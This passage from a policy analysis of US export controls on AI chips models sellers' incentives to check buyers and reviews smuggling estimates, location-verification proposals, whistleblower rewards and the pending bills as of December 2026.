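A seller doesn't know in advance which buyers are bad, so it also has to consider the sales it would lose by checking. Suppose it receives 100 orders worth $1 million each, 20 of which would end in a violation. Checks would expose 15 of those 20, and the seller would refuse them. The table shows the seller's expected profit after maximum penalties, assuming the checks cost nothing.

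| Seller | Margin | Never checks | Checks and refuses 15 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporter | 10 percent | $0 | $6 million |
| Exporter | 70 percent | $60 million | $57 million |
| Upstream supplier | 10 percent | $9 million | $8.25 million |
| Upstream supplier | 70 percent | $69 million | $59.25 million |

The low-margin exporter that never checks earns $10 million and expects five penalties of $2 million each. If it checks, it earns $8.5 million on 85 sales and expects to pay $2.5 million in penalties. It is the only seller in the table that makes more money by checking. Even under strict liability, the exporter with a 70 percent margin has no financial reason to check, because a 25 percent chance of a penalty is below its break-even point.

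These results depend on invented numbers, particularly the one case in ten. The model also leaves out prison, the loss of export privileges, legal fees, damage to reputation and the possibility of several penalties for one order. Nor does it account for most managers not wanting to help smugglers, even when it pays.

Scarcity may matter more than any of these. When a designer can't make enough chips to meet demand, it can sell a refused buyer's chips to someone else. If honest customers bought the chips from all 15 refused orders, the upstream supplier with a 70 percent margin would expect to make $69.75 million with checks and $69 million without them. The criticism is therefore strongest when chips are plentiful and the seller can't replace a lost sale.

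### How much smuggling there is

The one-in-four chance of discovery comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates how much computing power smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, about a third of China's total AI computing power, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch, a research group, combined two estimates of how many chips were diverted to China. The first started with public allegations of diversion, which totaled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced that total to account for false reports and chips that may never have reached China, then scaled it up for undiscovered cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers in China's gray market by the volume each might sell and adjusted for chips that bypass dealers, which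 gave about 700,000.

The allegations are concentrated in two disputed cases. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about 252,000 of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's list of diversion cases. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the chips apparently missing from Megaspeed reached China. The assumption that a quarter of diversion is detected is also uncertain, because it draws partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch could not confidently choose between a detection rate of 10 percent and one of 80 percent. At 10 percent, an exporter with a 10 percent margin would still lose money on average from a bad sale. Deterring an exporter with a 70 percent margin would require a detection rate above 35 percent.

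Even one in four is probably too high a rate to use in the model, because Epoch counts cases uncovered by journalists as well as by the authorities. A newspaper can trace servers to Shanghai without BIS ever penalizing the companies that supplied them.

Other estimates support the conclusion that smuggling is large. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch estimated 169,000 for the same year but used part of their method, so the two estimates aren't independent. Both are well above the thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year that CNAS (2023) thought smugglers could manage. None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

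BIS appears to lack the capacity to police smuggling on this scale. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tighter controls, cites a *Financial Times* report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in three months, and argues that BIS cannot keep up. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes BIS's ability to enforce its controls as "seriously lacking" in an *Issue Brief* on whistleblower rewards. Both groups were arguing for new legislation, but Epoch notes a long gap between BIS's hold on Super Micro's shipments to the Southeast Asian company and the public indictment. This suggests that even a case BIS has noticed can take a long time to reach court.

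### Changing the legal test

A negligence test would make it easier for BIS to penalize suppliers that never inquired. If BIS could then win 60 percent of its cases against them, the chance of a penalty on a bad sale in the model would rise from 2.5 to 15 percent. That would deter a supplier with a 10 percent margin, but not one with a 70 percent margin. The chip industry opposed a reasonable-person test in 2004, and, based on their supporters' descriptions, none of the main chip bills now before Congress would revive it.

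Mandatory customer checks would make failing to look a violation in itself, so BIS wouldn't have to prove what the seller knew. The foundry rule comes close to this, and BIS's November 2026 rule calls for "robust due diligence". A House member has urged the government to enforce a Biden-era rule to ensure that "chipmakers conduct adequate due diligence on their customers", according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. But a seller can complete every form and still accept forged documents, and checks that covered only exports wouldn't apply to the chip designer.

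A safe harbor would protect a seller that verified its buyer and reported the results. It would help exporters most, because they face strict liability, and would do little for an upstream supplier whose risk is already 2.5 percent. To give that supplier a reason to look, Congress or BIS would have to combine the safe harbor with a stricter test. BIS tried this combination in 2004, but exporters found the protection too slow and too narrow. Press accounts of this year's defense bill mention no safe harbor.

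### Location checks in chips

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" for detecting diversion. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one option, in which a server at a known location pings the chip and times the authenticated reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. If a server in Osaka gets a reply in four thousandths of a second, the chip is within 600 kilometers and can't be in Shanghai, which is more than 1,300 kilometers away. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, because the network might be congested.

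In September 2026 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, which compares the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It favors a central ping-based system supplemented by physical inspections. CSET concluded that such checks would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" to those running the system. It also warned of significant shortcomings that had received too little attention.

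An earlier IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about the price of a few AI servers. CSET's proposal is broader, and someone would have to pay for inspections as well as servers.

Location checks would weaken the incentive to remain ignorant, because the company would receive information without anyone there deciding to ask for it. If the chip designer ran the system, a reply from the wrong country would be a red flag for its next sale to the same buyer. CSET would prefer to have a third party certified by BIS run it, to avoid conflicts of interest. The designer's knowledge would then depend on what the third party told it. Location checks also can't show whether a buyer has a Chinese parent or which companies rent its servers.

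The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March 2026 doesn't require pings. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), it would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose some form of security mechanism, and "periodic on-site audits" would count. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that an operator could move chips before a scheduled inspection. This is a sound criticism of announced visits, but the Commerce Department could order surprise ones.

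As introduced in 2025, the bill would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A reporting duty alone has the same flaw as the knowledge standard, since a company with no evidence has nothing to report. The duty would be more useful alongside compulsory location checks.

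FDD Action and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation support the bill, as does the conservative Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request for confirmation.

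### Rewards for whistleblowers

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay people who report export violations. The House version would offer 10 to 30 percent of a collected fine if the fine exceeds $1 million, and protect employees from retaliation, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Foreigners could claim rewards too. A whistleblower could receive between $9.5 million and $28.6 million from a fine the size of Cadence's $95.3 million BIS penalty.

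Employee reports to BIS address the upstream supplier's advantage more directly than location checks do. An employee can report that a manager ordered the sales team not to ask who the final customer was, which is evidence of willful avoidance. A company that never collected the information and never discussed doing so would still face little risk from such reports.

IAPS expects the whistleblower program to pay for itself through new penalties. It cites the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, which has helped generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. Export cases may produce less, because many smugglers are small foreign companies with few assets that BIS can reach.

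### Where the bills stand

Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, sponsored the whistleblower bill, which passed the Senate unanimously, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Warner's office. In June 2026 Representative Tom Kean proposed adding it to the House version of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act.

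The Chip Security Act has moved with two other measures, and American Compass, a conservative think tank, published a letter asking Congress to include all three in the defense bill. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, writes that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them when Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, signed off on December 3.

| Bill | Main provision | Status on December 4, 2026 |
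|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Location checks or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March; leaders agreed to add it to the defense bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | At least 18 months without sales of Blackwell-class chips to China | The same committee approved it 42–2 in January; leaders agreed to add it to the defense bill |
| MATCH Act | Tighter limits on foreign chipmaking equipment for China | The same committee approved a version; leaders agreed to add it to the defense bill |
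| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | Passed the Senate on May 20 and went to the House; not one of the three bills in the reported deal |
| National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027 | Annual defense policy | Final text expected within days; not yet law |

Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the three measures have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in the bill. But last year Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied successfully to remove a similar chip measure.

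### Industry's objections

Companies object to the cost of verification, which is hardest on small distributors. A large server maker can spread the cost of an ownership database over thousands of orders, but a distributor that sells ten servers a year can't. A central ping system would help because each distributor wouldn't have to pay for its own. The Heritage Foundation points out that the Chip Security Act allows physical checks as well as software, though under the committee's text the Commerce Department decides which methods are acceptable. Small distributors can't be exempt, because smugglers would then buy through them.

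Sellers also complain that they can't tell how much checking is enough. "High probability" and "robust due diligence" are vague, and a negligence test would be too. Specific requirements, such as a ping from every chip once a week or a shareholder register for every new customer, would give sellers clearer notice. Smugglers would also learn the requirements, so BIS would still need a general rule for suspicious facts that those requirements missed.

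Another objection is that stricter rules will send customers to foreign rivals. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, urged Congress to keep the chip measures out of the defense bill to avoid harming the industry. Supporters answer that buyers have no equivalent alternative. FDD Action (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who estimated that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and expected them to be seventeen times as powerful by 2027.

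That answer is convincing for customers who need the fastest chips, but less so for a government or company that doesn't want American officials to know where its computers are. Nvidia has campaigned against "backdoors", "kill switches" and "spyware" in its products. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text doesn't require any mechanism that could disable a chip. Some foreign buyers may still distrust a chip that reports its location, and a third party trusted by both sides would probably reassure them more than a promise from Nvidia or BIS.
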